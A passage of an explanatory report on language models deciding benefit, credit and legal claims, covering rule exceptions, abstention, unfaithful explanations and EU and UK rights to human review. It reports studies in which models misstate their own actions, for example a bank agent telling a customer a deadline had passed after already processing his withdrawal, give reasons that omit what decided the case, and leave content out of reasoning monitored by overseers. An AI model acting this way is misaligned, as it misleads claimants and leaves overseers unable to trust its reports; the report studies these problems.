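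Next, the researchers had the model reason in writing, applying the policy and analysing the exception before it reached a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell only from 45.3 to 40.6 points. The number of versions in which its refusal rate differed significantly from people's fell from all 60 to 51. That second drop may be partly due to the small sample of ten requests per version, which makes real differences harder to detect.

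The third remedy was *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The examples here were people's answers, either a bare yes or no or an answer with the person's explanation. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
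| Trained with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

After training with explanations, GPT-4o almost always bought the $10.01 flour, with comments such as "It's only a penny more".

The abstract's claim that explanations are critical fits only the GPT-4o results, since Gemini did slightly better without them. The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven. OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training files, so the researchers could train GPT-4o on yes-or-no answers for only four scenarios and on explanations for five.

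The last row of the table matters most for unanticipated cases. The researchers trained each model on one scenario and tested it on the other nine, so a model trained on the flour purchase might have to decide about a loan. Most of the improvement carried over. To check whether the models had only learned to say yes more often, the researchers shuffled the six versions of each scenario and compared the models' answers with people's again. The models matched people much better in the true order, so they had learned something about which exceptions people find reasonable.

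But the new scenarios were still a lot like the old ones. Each was a few sentences long, stated one policy and pointed out the exception. An official usually has to find the exception first, in a file like the widow's 46-page asylum transcript.

### A war-crimes appeal with a sympathetic defendant

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested a model on a more serious decision, the appeal of a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. It repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge received a precedent that either supported or undermined the conviction. The judges also read either that the commander was remorseful and had later worked for reconciliation or that he had mocked the tribunal. His later conduct should not affect whether he is guilty, although a judge might treat remorse as a clue to what he had intended.

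Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, the model upheld the conviction every time. Judges upheld it 40% of the time, and law students who took the same test upheld it 91% of the time. Across the whole experiment, the defendant's character influenced the judges, but the precedent had no significant effect on them. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons.

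The model ignored a fact outside the rule both in this case and in the flour scenario, but only the flour decision looks foolish. Judges are supposed to ignore facts that the law makes irrelevant. When a case is unanticipated, a decision-maker has to distinguish irrelevant facts from those the rule-maker should have considered. A model that ignores both kinds will correctly disregard the irrelevant facts but miss the ones that should affect the decision.

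Instructions to decide differently also had little effect on GPT-4o. Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, but the defendant's character still had no significant effect on its decisions. When they asked it to decide as a *legal realist*, who thinks policy and morality shape judges' decisions, it upheld the conviction again and used policy arguments to defend the precedent, much as it used consequences to justify leaving the flour on the shelf.

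GPT-4o did respond to the defendant's character when one prompt asked it to judge, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court was correct. Posner and Saran describe this as more like a human judge. But they also report that GPT-4o was *more* likely to agree with the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic, whereas the judges were less likely to.

One study concludes that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, since it decided like a student. This inference is weak because it rests on a single case. The judges also had only an hour, and three of the 31 chose an outcome that contradicted their own written reasons, which GPT-4o never did.

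In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide justly. People balanced the two. If the same holds for benefits decisions, a single line in an agency's instructions to a model could affect the decision more than anything in the claimant's file.

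### What has changed with newer models

Newer models have replaced all 13 models in the flour study and the three that Katz and Zamir tested. None of the newer tests described here repeats the ten scenarios, so it is unclear whether today's best models would buy the flour.

Posner and Saran reran the war-crimes appeal on newer models. The most recent, Gemini 3 Pro, followed precedent and showed no sympathy effect. Its decisions differed from the judges' by an average of about 60 percentage points, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. Some other models responded to sympathy, though not always in the defendant's favour. In *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-5 decided which state's law applied to a car accident, a problem that 61 federal judges had faced earlier. It made no errors by the experiment's standard, significantly fewer than the judges.

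Following the law also means applying its written exceptions, which often take the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules of this kind. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. All seven errors were wrongful refusals, and when the researchers repeated those cases ten times each, the model got them wrong every time. Telling it to consider each exemption separately reduced the wrongful refusals to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

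By April, the error rate had fallen from 10% to 1.5%, although the model's name had not changed. That is an improvement, but an agency that had tested the model in March would not have known that it now decided some cases differently. (Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which makes software that runs such rules as code, so they have an interest in showing that language models are unreliable.)

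Models came closer to people's decisions in a test that gave them a business goal to weigh against the rule. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) uses 1,200 versions of dilemmas in which the two conflict. For instance, a company wants to keep its customers long term, but its warranty excludes damage they cause. Most versions add a reason to bend the rule, such as loyalty to an old client in trouble. The model can comply, make an exception or pass the case to a superior. Advanced models mostly decided as working people did, except that they were much less willing to break a rule for a personal reward. Some of the rigidity in the flour study may therefore come from prompts that stated a rule but no wider goal.

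*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the most recent models come closest to human judgement on ambiguous refund, warranty and claim requests. In one example, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. GPT-6.1 Sol matched the consensus of three human reviewers on 94.9% of such ambiguous requests.

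Adding similar past cases made the best models worse. When a search tool supplied three past cases with the correct decisions, agreement with the reviewers fell by about 15 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20 for Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called the ten minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience after reading about guests who had no water at all. When the past cases were shown without their decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests if those cases were strong. An agency that gave a model examples of severe hardship to make it more humane might instead make it harsher towards everyone else.

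### From a shopping trip to a benefits claim

The friend who set the flour budget can forgive an extra cent because the money is hers, but a benefits official spends public money under limits set by a legislature. The food-stamp scenario leaves unclear whether the counsellor has legal power to help a family with $151. If she doesn't, refusing is legally correct, however petty it looks, and the useful response is to help the family find another route or tell someone who can change the rule, which the yes-or-no format doesn't allow.

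Australia's aged-care assessors are in this position. A model in their place that raised a woman's funding because she had motor neurone disease would be breaking the rules, even if most people approved. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral accept that rigidity may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. They add that professionals might follow policy more closely than the laypeople in their study.

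Popular opinion is an odd standard for judging models. In the study's university scenario, a paper is due at noon, and a student who misread "12pm" as midnight hands it in late. People rejected the paper more often when it arrived at 12:30pm than at 6:30pm. Perhaps they didn't believe the excuse from someone only half an hour late, or perhaps the difference was chance, since only about 50 people judged each version. Either way, a model would score as less human if it was more lenient at 12:30pm than at 6:30pm.

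In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) similarly object that judges who use language models to find the ordinary meaning of a law replace a legal decision with the combined opinions and biases of many people. The same criticism would apply to a model fine-tuned on survey answers and used to decide claims, particularly if the claimants belonged to an unpopular group.

Matching people's refusal *rates* can also make a model treat identical claimants differently. If 60% of people would excuse a late claim, a model with no gap would excuse it in 60% of runs. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have a gap of 40 points, but it would be better for a public agency because it would treat identical claimants alike.

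### The same case in different words

An agency's choice of supplier can also change the answers it gets. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested whether models would recommend breaking a contract for a better deal and compensating the other side. GPT-5 recommended this every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

Rewording a case usually makes little difference to a single model's decision. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical decisions, replacing 20% to 100% of the words in the phrases describing what mattered to the patient. On average, the models departed from their usual decision less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five model families gave the same moral verdict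 on at least nine of ten reworded pairs, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Changing demographic details altered at least one of GPT-5.5's verdicts in two of ten scenarios, and in one of ten when the model reasoned first.

Borderline cases are much less stable. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models classified requirements by whether software could check them or whether they needed judgement. The researchers then added neutral wording around each one. Claude Opus contradicted its own answer on 33% of borderline items but only 5% of clear ones, and GPT-4o on 44% and 7%. If 95% of an agency's cases were clear and 5% borderline, Opus's rates would give an overall figure of about 6%:

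0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 33% ≈ 6.4%

A manager would probably find that acceptable, although it would hide the fact that a third of the difficult cases depended on phrasing.

A model may grant a request in one run and refuse the same request in another. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) had models handle simulated customers whose returns fell under ambiguous parts of Amazon's policy. Four models all reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios. When the researchers repeated the conversations, two runs of the same model agreed between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model. Human reviewers also disagreed about which outcomes were reasonable, so the models weren't necessarily wrong.

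The same experiment offers some evidence that a flexible model may favour people who argue better, though it didn't test this directly. Results were slightly more favourable to extraverted and neurotic customers, and slightly less favourable to agreeable ones. The correlations were tiny, at 0.11 or less, and the study used only ten customer profiles, so some other trait of those profiles could explain the correlations.

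A model can also make an exception without telling the customer. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), models acted as bank agents, and a typical mistake was to process a credit withdrawal after the deadline. When the customer then asked for an exception, the agent replied that the withdrawal period had expired, even though it had already processed the withdrawal.

Rewording tests keep the facts of a claim the same, so they reveal little about how a model treats people who explain themselves poorly. Suppose two men miss a benefits deadline because they were in hospital. One writes that he was admitted four days before the deadline and attaches his discharge letter. The other writes, "Sorry its late, been poorly." A model could be consistent across wordings and still excuse only the first man, since the second hasn't mentioned the hospital. A caseworker with a few spare minutes would ask the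 second man what had happened.

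## Whether language models recognise cases they lack the facts to decide

The man who wrote "Sorry its late, been poorly" had a good excuse, a hospital stay, which his letter didn't mention. To treat him fairly, a language model would have to recognise that a fact was missing, then ask him for it or leave the decision to someone who would. If it refused him anyway, it would have to state what it based the refusal on, so that he could see that nobody had considered his hospital stay. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others.

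### Questions that cannot be answered

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models decline to answer when they should. It covers 20 models and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The paper uses *abstention* for any response that avoids a definite answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for clarification. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

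The questions come from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others are vague about what the person wants or leave out a key fact, and these are the most like an incomplete benefit claim. The researchers made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. For example, a problem about a farmer's 12 hens might be cut to "How many eggs does he collect in a week?"

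A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score was *recall*:

recall = unanswerable questions on which the model abstained ÷ all unanswerable questions

Recall, the share of questions a model should have declined that it did decline, ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. GPT-4o, the model behind the Home Office's asylum summaries, was one of the two best on average. Size made almost no difference among the Llama models, although the largest was about 50 times bigger than the smallest. Needless abstention was fairly rare.

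Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average when they lacked the facts to answer. When one of the two was allowed to reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems but abstained no more often, and on one dataset less often. Sometimes it made up the missing fact and carried on. The researchers suspect that this training rewards definite answers. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and tests of OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort gave mixed results.

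### Doubts that never reach the answer

The reasoning models often wrote down doubts but still gave a definite answer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) also found that most of the reasoning models it tested flagged a question as possibly unsolvable very early, but kept rereading it and abstained in only a small proportion of cases. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that models internally distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones but failed to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

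A caseworker who sees only the final answer would therefore miss a warning that the model had already produced. Kirichenko and colleagues found a partial remedy in standing instructions that described when a model should abstain. With these instructions, models abstained more often when they should have, with few additional needless abstentions. The researchers doubt that this fixes the models' underlying difficulty with uncertainty, but an agency could adopt it quickly.

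A model can also abstain too often. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval part 3 testing nuanced capabilities* points out that a very literal model might refuse every question about eligibility for SNAP, the US food-stamp programme, because users never supply all the relevant facts.

### How 2026 models compare

Newer models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with another wrong one. The grandmother's two-option form also had no correct option.

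When the correct option was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. A model that recognised when the correct option was missing would abstain far more often in those cases. Removing it increased abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

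Suppose 50 of an agency's 1,000 forms lack the right option, and a model abstains at ChatGPT Astra's rates:

sound forms: 950 × 0.63 ≈ 599 abstentions

defective forms: 50 × 0.741 ≈ 37 abstentions

share of abstentions that reveal a defect = 37 ÷ (599 + 37) ≈ 6%

An official who picked forms at random would find a defect in 5% of them, so the model's abstentions would be almost useless as a warning. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model may have abstained on science questions that were too hard for it to answer, and it would probably abstain much less on a benefit form.

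*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on robot instructions paired with pictures, and the best model abstained 39% of the time. The models abstained in 41% of cases when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but in under 3% when it could refer to more than one object. If benefit claims work the same way, a model would flag a blank box far more often than an ambiguous sentence such as "my grandson stays with me", which could mean at weekends or permanently. More reasoning effort again reduced abstention, this time in the GPT 5.4 family.

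### Food-stamp questions

Models have been getting better at answering real questions about benefits. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* reports a test of about 45 models on one question about SNAP's limits on savings. Many websites are misleading about these limits, because most states do not apply them to most applicants. Models from early 2024 gave harmful answers, but answers became much more accurate over the next 18 months.

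Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* is a broader test, with 459 SNAP questions from all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Policy experts approved an average of seven criteria for a good answer to each question, and a model's score is the share of criteria it meets. GPT-5.5 simulated the client, and Claude Opus 4.7 marked the answers. Claude's marks matched experts' marks on 80.6% of a sample of criteria, so small differences between models' scores are unreliable.

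The June 2026 study compared four set-ups, using 230 of the questions. The average scores were:

| | Single reply | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Without web search | 28.2% | 52.7% |
| With web search | 32.7% | 58.4% |

By 12 October the best model, Claude Opus 5, had reached 76.9% with both conversation and search. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59.3%, although it had done very well on the ambiguous refund requests in the study by Yao, Chen and colleagues. The refund test included the policy, but SNAP procedures vary by state and sometimes by county, and agencies don't publish all of them.

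These percentages count criteria, so they don't show how many households would get a complete answer. If a model met each of seven criteria with an independent probability of 0.77, it would meet all seven for only 16% of questions:

0.77⁷ ≈ 0.16

The true share is probably higher, because a model that understands a question will tend to meet several criteria together. An incomplete answer may also be right on the main point.

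Vals AI breaks down its results by topic but doesn't separate ordinary households from unusual ones, and it chose questions that reflect common problems. In the June study, models averaged 66% on student eligibility, 55% on who counts as part of a household and 52% on immigration status, though the last figure comes from only six questions. Its experts also found that accuracy dropped when a question combined several rules, such as household membership, deductions from income and a state's own thresholds.

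All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* reports, without figures, that models in a small test generally did well on simple households and struggled as the cases became more complicated. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small and now old. The evidence suggests that unusual households get worse answers, but it can't show how much worse for current models.

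### Why a good explanation proves little

A model writes its explanation by predicting words, as it does all its text, and this process doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches what determined the decision. Most case files contain facts that could support either outcome, so a plausible reason is usually available for either one.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested language models on pairs of invented loan applications that differed in one respect. In one pair, which differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one application and rejected the other. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected him, but as outweighed by his creditworthiness when it approved him. It did not mention religion as a reason in either case.

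Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed within a pair, the model cited religion as a consideration in only 12.4% of cases. That figure includes even remarks that religion was "not a factor".

The 12.4% may still make the explanations look worse than they were. The model answered each version only once, so some decisions may have changed by chance, with no religious influence for the explanation to mention. The researchers were also looking for hidden influences, so they excluded any that the model cited in more than 30% of the changed decisions. Their results therefore show that explanations can omit influences on a decision, but not how often this happens in general.

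Other researchers plant a misleading hint in a question and look at the cases where it changes the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models and found that their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of such cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% by model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that only the reasoning mentioned the hint in 55.4% of cases, and neither the reasoning nor the final answer did in another 11.8%. Only about a third of the final answers mentioned it, and an agency would probably base its letter to the applicant on the final answer. Planted hints are artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found reasoning that omitted important parts of a decision when no hint had been planted.

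People give incomplete reasons as well, as the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment did.

If a lender copied Claude's explanation into a refusal letter, the applicant would read that his debts were too high for his income. He might spend a year paying them down, even though the model had approved the same debts in a slightly different file. The lender could easily find out more by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the application many times to allow for chance. A loan officer couldn't be tested this way because he would remember the file.

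Such a test covers only the facts that somebody thinks of changing. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model read sample applications and propose facts to change, which revealed preferences that earlier researchers had not checked for. For example, the model QwQ-32B favoured job applicants with better Spanish but rarely cited this as a reason.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers and researchers often use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning. A benefits agency might hope to audit decisions in the same way, but that depends on the written reasoning including the factors that influenced the decision.

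AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make such checks possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the previous best was about six minutes.

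Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they were less able to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

Working out the grandmother's grant takes a few lines of arithmetic, so a model that can solve a 40-minute problem silently could presumably decide her claim without writing down the deciding factor. An agency that found nothing suspicious in the written reasoning could not conclude that the decision was sound. But AISI did not test benefit or credit decisions, and its results don't show that models conceal their reasons for refusing claimants. Written reasoning is still useful when it contains relevant information, such as a doubt about a missing fact.

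### What a conversation can catch

A language model can still tell a client which fact it is missing, which a form cannot do. In a sample conversation published by Vals AI, a simulated client asks how long leftover SNAP benefits will stay on a Missouri card. States may remove benefits after 274 days without any card activity, or 274 days after each deposit whether or not the client uses the card. The model searched for Missouri's choice, could not find it, and told the client so. It advised planning for the second, stricter rule and gave the client the exact question to ask the state office. According to the test's notes, Missouri uses the stricter rule, so a client who followed the advice would have lost no benefits.

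The grandmother could benefit in the same way. The two-option form gave her no way to report that there were no court papers. If a model's answer was that she had to be the boy's guardian to claim, she could reply with that fact, and the model could use it in its next answer.

Vals AI attributes the 24.5-point gain from conversation to the models' ability to ask follow-up questions, as a caseworker would. But in its own sample conversation, the model gave a long answer straight away without asking anything, and the client then sent a list of five detailed queries, which the man who had "been poorly" would not have done. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a persistent, articulate client, played by a model that followed its instructions almost perfectly.

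Some systems are designed to ask people for missing facts. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) describes one that writes a program and uses it to plan which questions to ask a person about benefits. One training scheme requires applicants to be out of work and to meet a further condition, such as having been in foster care, so the system doesn't need to ask someone with a job about foster care. But questions drawn from the eligibility rules cover only the facts those rules mention.

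Another approach divides the work between a model and written formulas. In *PeerCoPilot* (2025), a tool for staff at mental health organisations, GPT-4 extracts facts such as age, monthly income and savings from text, and formulas then assess whether the person is likely to qualify for each benefit. This avoids the risk of relying on the model for calculations. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) found that the best model in July 2025 got fewer than a third of simplified US tax returns right.

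However, a formula can use only the facts it has fields for. It would use the grandmother's age, income and savings from her comment, but again omit the missing court papers. PeerCoPilot also suggests follow-up questions for staff to ask, which could reveal such a fact.

*Due Process on Hold* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

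### How to compare models with written rules

None of these tests directly compares a language model with a rule-based system by giving both the same claims and checking their answers against the right outcome. Pokharel and colleagues came closest. They compared language models' rankings of homeless households with the scores that agencies already used, to see which better predicted who received intensive help. Both predicted it weakly, and the models did no better than the scores. Neither predicted it at all for families and young people.

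That result is hard to interpret because who got help also depended on what housing was available. Caseworkers' decisions can also be wrong, so a proper comparison would need experts to determine the right outcome independently.

The right answer also has to follow from the information the system is given. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found two records with identical visible text in ShARC, a set of test questions about applying rules. In both, someone from Minnesota who plans to study nursing asks about a benefit that is open only to Native Americans. The expected response in one record is to ask whether the person is Native American, but in the other it is "No", because a hidden field contains the answer. A model that sensibly asked both times would be marked wrong on the second.

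A single accuracy figure would hide the differences that matter most to unanticipated cases. These invented results are for 1,000 claims, 50 of them unusual:

| | Written rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims decided correctly | 940 | 920 |
| Ordinary claims decided wrongly | 10 | 30 |
| Unusual claims decided correctly | 5 | 30 |
| Unusual claims stopped or passed to an official | 25 | 5 |
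| Unusual claims decided wrongly | 20 | 15 |

Here the model looks slightly better overall than the written rules, with 950 correct decisions against 945, and it gets six times as many unusual claims right. But if every wrong decision looks like an ordinary one, the model also produces more silent failures, 45 against 30, and most of them fall on ordinary claimants whose claims the written rules would have decided correctly.

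Researchers would need to run each claim several times, since a model's answer can vary, and measure how much delay needless questions cause. They would also have to include claimants who explain themselves badly, and check whether a correction from the claimant changes the result. They should test both systems together with the officials who use them, because a clerk who can phone the grandmother may rescue a claim the software has stopped.

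## Legal rights to reasons and human review

A clerk can correct a claim that software got wrong only if somebody asks her to review it. In the European Union, people have a legal right to ask for human review when a computer alone has made an important decision about them, under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from judging people's behaviour by automated processing alone.

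### When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another decision that qualifies. The article covers any kind of software, including written rules, learned scores and language models.

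Article 22 is worded as a right but works as a ban. According to the EU's top court in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected. The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person state her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. If a law authorises the automation, as it might for a benefits agency, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, but the court held that those safeguards must include the same rights.

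The word "solely" excludes many systems. HMRC said that its staff made each decision to stop Child Benefit, Amsterdam had an employee check each flag, and an official decides every UK asylum claim. But under European regulators' guidelines, human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". In a 2025 draft, the Dutch data protection authority added that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software (reported in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). By that standard, if an EU country copied Australia's aged-care tool, its assessors might not count as meaningful human involvement, because they must accept the funding level they are given.

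### When a credit score is itself the decision

The 2023 judgment concerned a German woman whose loan application was refused after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders made the decisions. SafeRent's lawyers made the same argument about landlords in Massachusetts.

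If SCHUFA had been right that it made no decision, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court closed this gap by holding that a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

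SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied, and the EU court left it to the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring. The ruling may not cover a lender that gives real weight to other evidence, such as payslips. Such a lender is probably also better for applicants with little credit history.

### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that contradicted the refusal by showing very good credit, and told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting".

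An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the company's account.

The EU court required the company to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because few people could follow either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

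Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company can't withhold everything by claiming a trade secret. The company must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The ruling requires more disclosure than Idaho accepted for its budget formula, which the state kept secret until a lawsuit forced its release.

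The customer won a final ruling in Austria in October 2019 but still did not have her explanation at the time of the EU judgment more than five years later. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the new guidance in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts if it flagged possible fraud or if customers rated them too low, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The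 incidents took place from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, explains that Uber's decisions to block drivers' accounts counted as automated because no human took part in them. They affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

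One sign of fraud was an unnecessary detour that raised the fare. Suppose a driver takes a longer route because police have just closed a bridge, and the closure isn't in Uber's map data. The software accurately records the route and the higher-than-expected fare, so an honest driver appears to have committed fraud. A person could ask him about the route before cutting off his income.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. Uber also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That small number matters more to the size of the fine than to whether Uber broke the law. Letting people dispute a decision afterwards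 is one of the safeguards Article 22 requires, but it does not make an automated decision lawful unless one of the exceptions also applies.

### The AI Act and the UK's new rules

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that "solely" excludes. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of a *high-risk* AI system, the person affected has a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official made the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk uses include assessing people for public benefits, credit and asylum.

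An asylum seeker in an EU country might learn through Article 86 that software had summarised her interview. Applicants in the UK are not told this. But the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, and a government could argue that a summary is preparatory. The Act's definition of AI also generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Article 86 would not help the grandmother with the two-option form. Nor does the article give anyone a right to have the decision reviewed.

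The start date is not entirely clear. Article 86 formally applied from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the EU gave final approval to amendments to the Act, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The amendments postpone the main rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. They postpone the article that defines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. Anyone who invokes the right before December 2027 will probably face a dispute over whether it applies yet.

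The UK, by contrast, has loosened its rules. It kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions without fitting one of the old exceptions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. They must still tell people about the decisions and let them respond, get a human to intervene, and contest the result.

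The UK Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The main loss for someone with unusual circumstances is that more organisations may now refuse her automatically and leave her to request human review afterwards.

The EU may loosen Article 22 too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under this text, according to PPC Land, a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), national governments agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026 and must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

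### The grandmother asks for a human

Suppose the grandmother lives in an EU country where the law lets the benefits agency decide claims by computer. The program treats her as a parent and awards her nothing because she earns $2,400 a month. No official saw the claim before the program refused it, so Article 22 applies.

She asks for an explanation, and the agency uses the method that the EU court suggested. It tells her that she would have received some money if her income had been below $2,000, the point at which the parent's grant falls to zero:

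500 − 0.5 × (2,000 − 1,000) = 0

That is concise and accurate, but it doesn't help her because, like Mary Louis's refusal letter, it covers only facts that the formula counted. If the agency also told her how a different answer under "relationship" would have affected the result, she might at least realise that the question mattered.

Her right to state her point of view is more useful, because it lets her supply what the form left out. She writes that the boy is her grandson and that she has no court papers. Article 16 of the GDPR also lets people complete incomplete data by adding a statement, which goes further than Colorado's right to correct inaccuracies.

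The result now depends on what the reviewer can see and do. If he sees only the fields on the form, he will redo the sum, get zero and confirm the refusal. If he reads her letter but his software lets him choose only "parent" or "legal guardian", he will still have to confirm it. She gets her $500 only if the reviewer reads the letter and has the power to apply the rules for relative carers. Article 22 does not specify what a reviewer must be able to see or change, so the Dutch regulator's insistence on real authority matters.

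A useless review could even leave her worse off, because the agency could then answer any further complaint by saying that a human has considered her case.

### How well reviewers correct software

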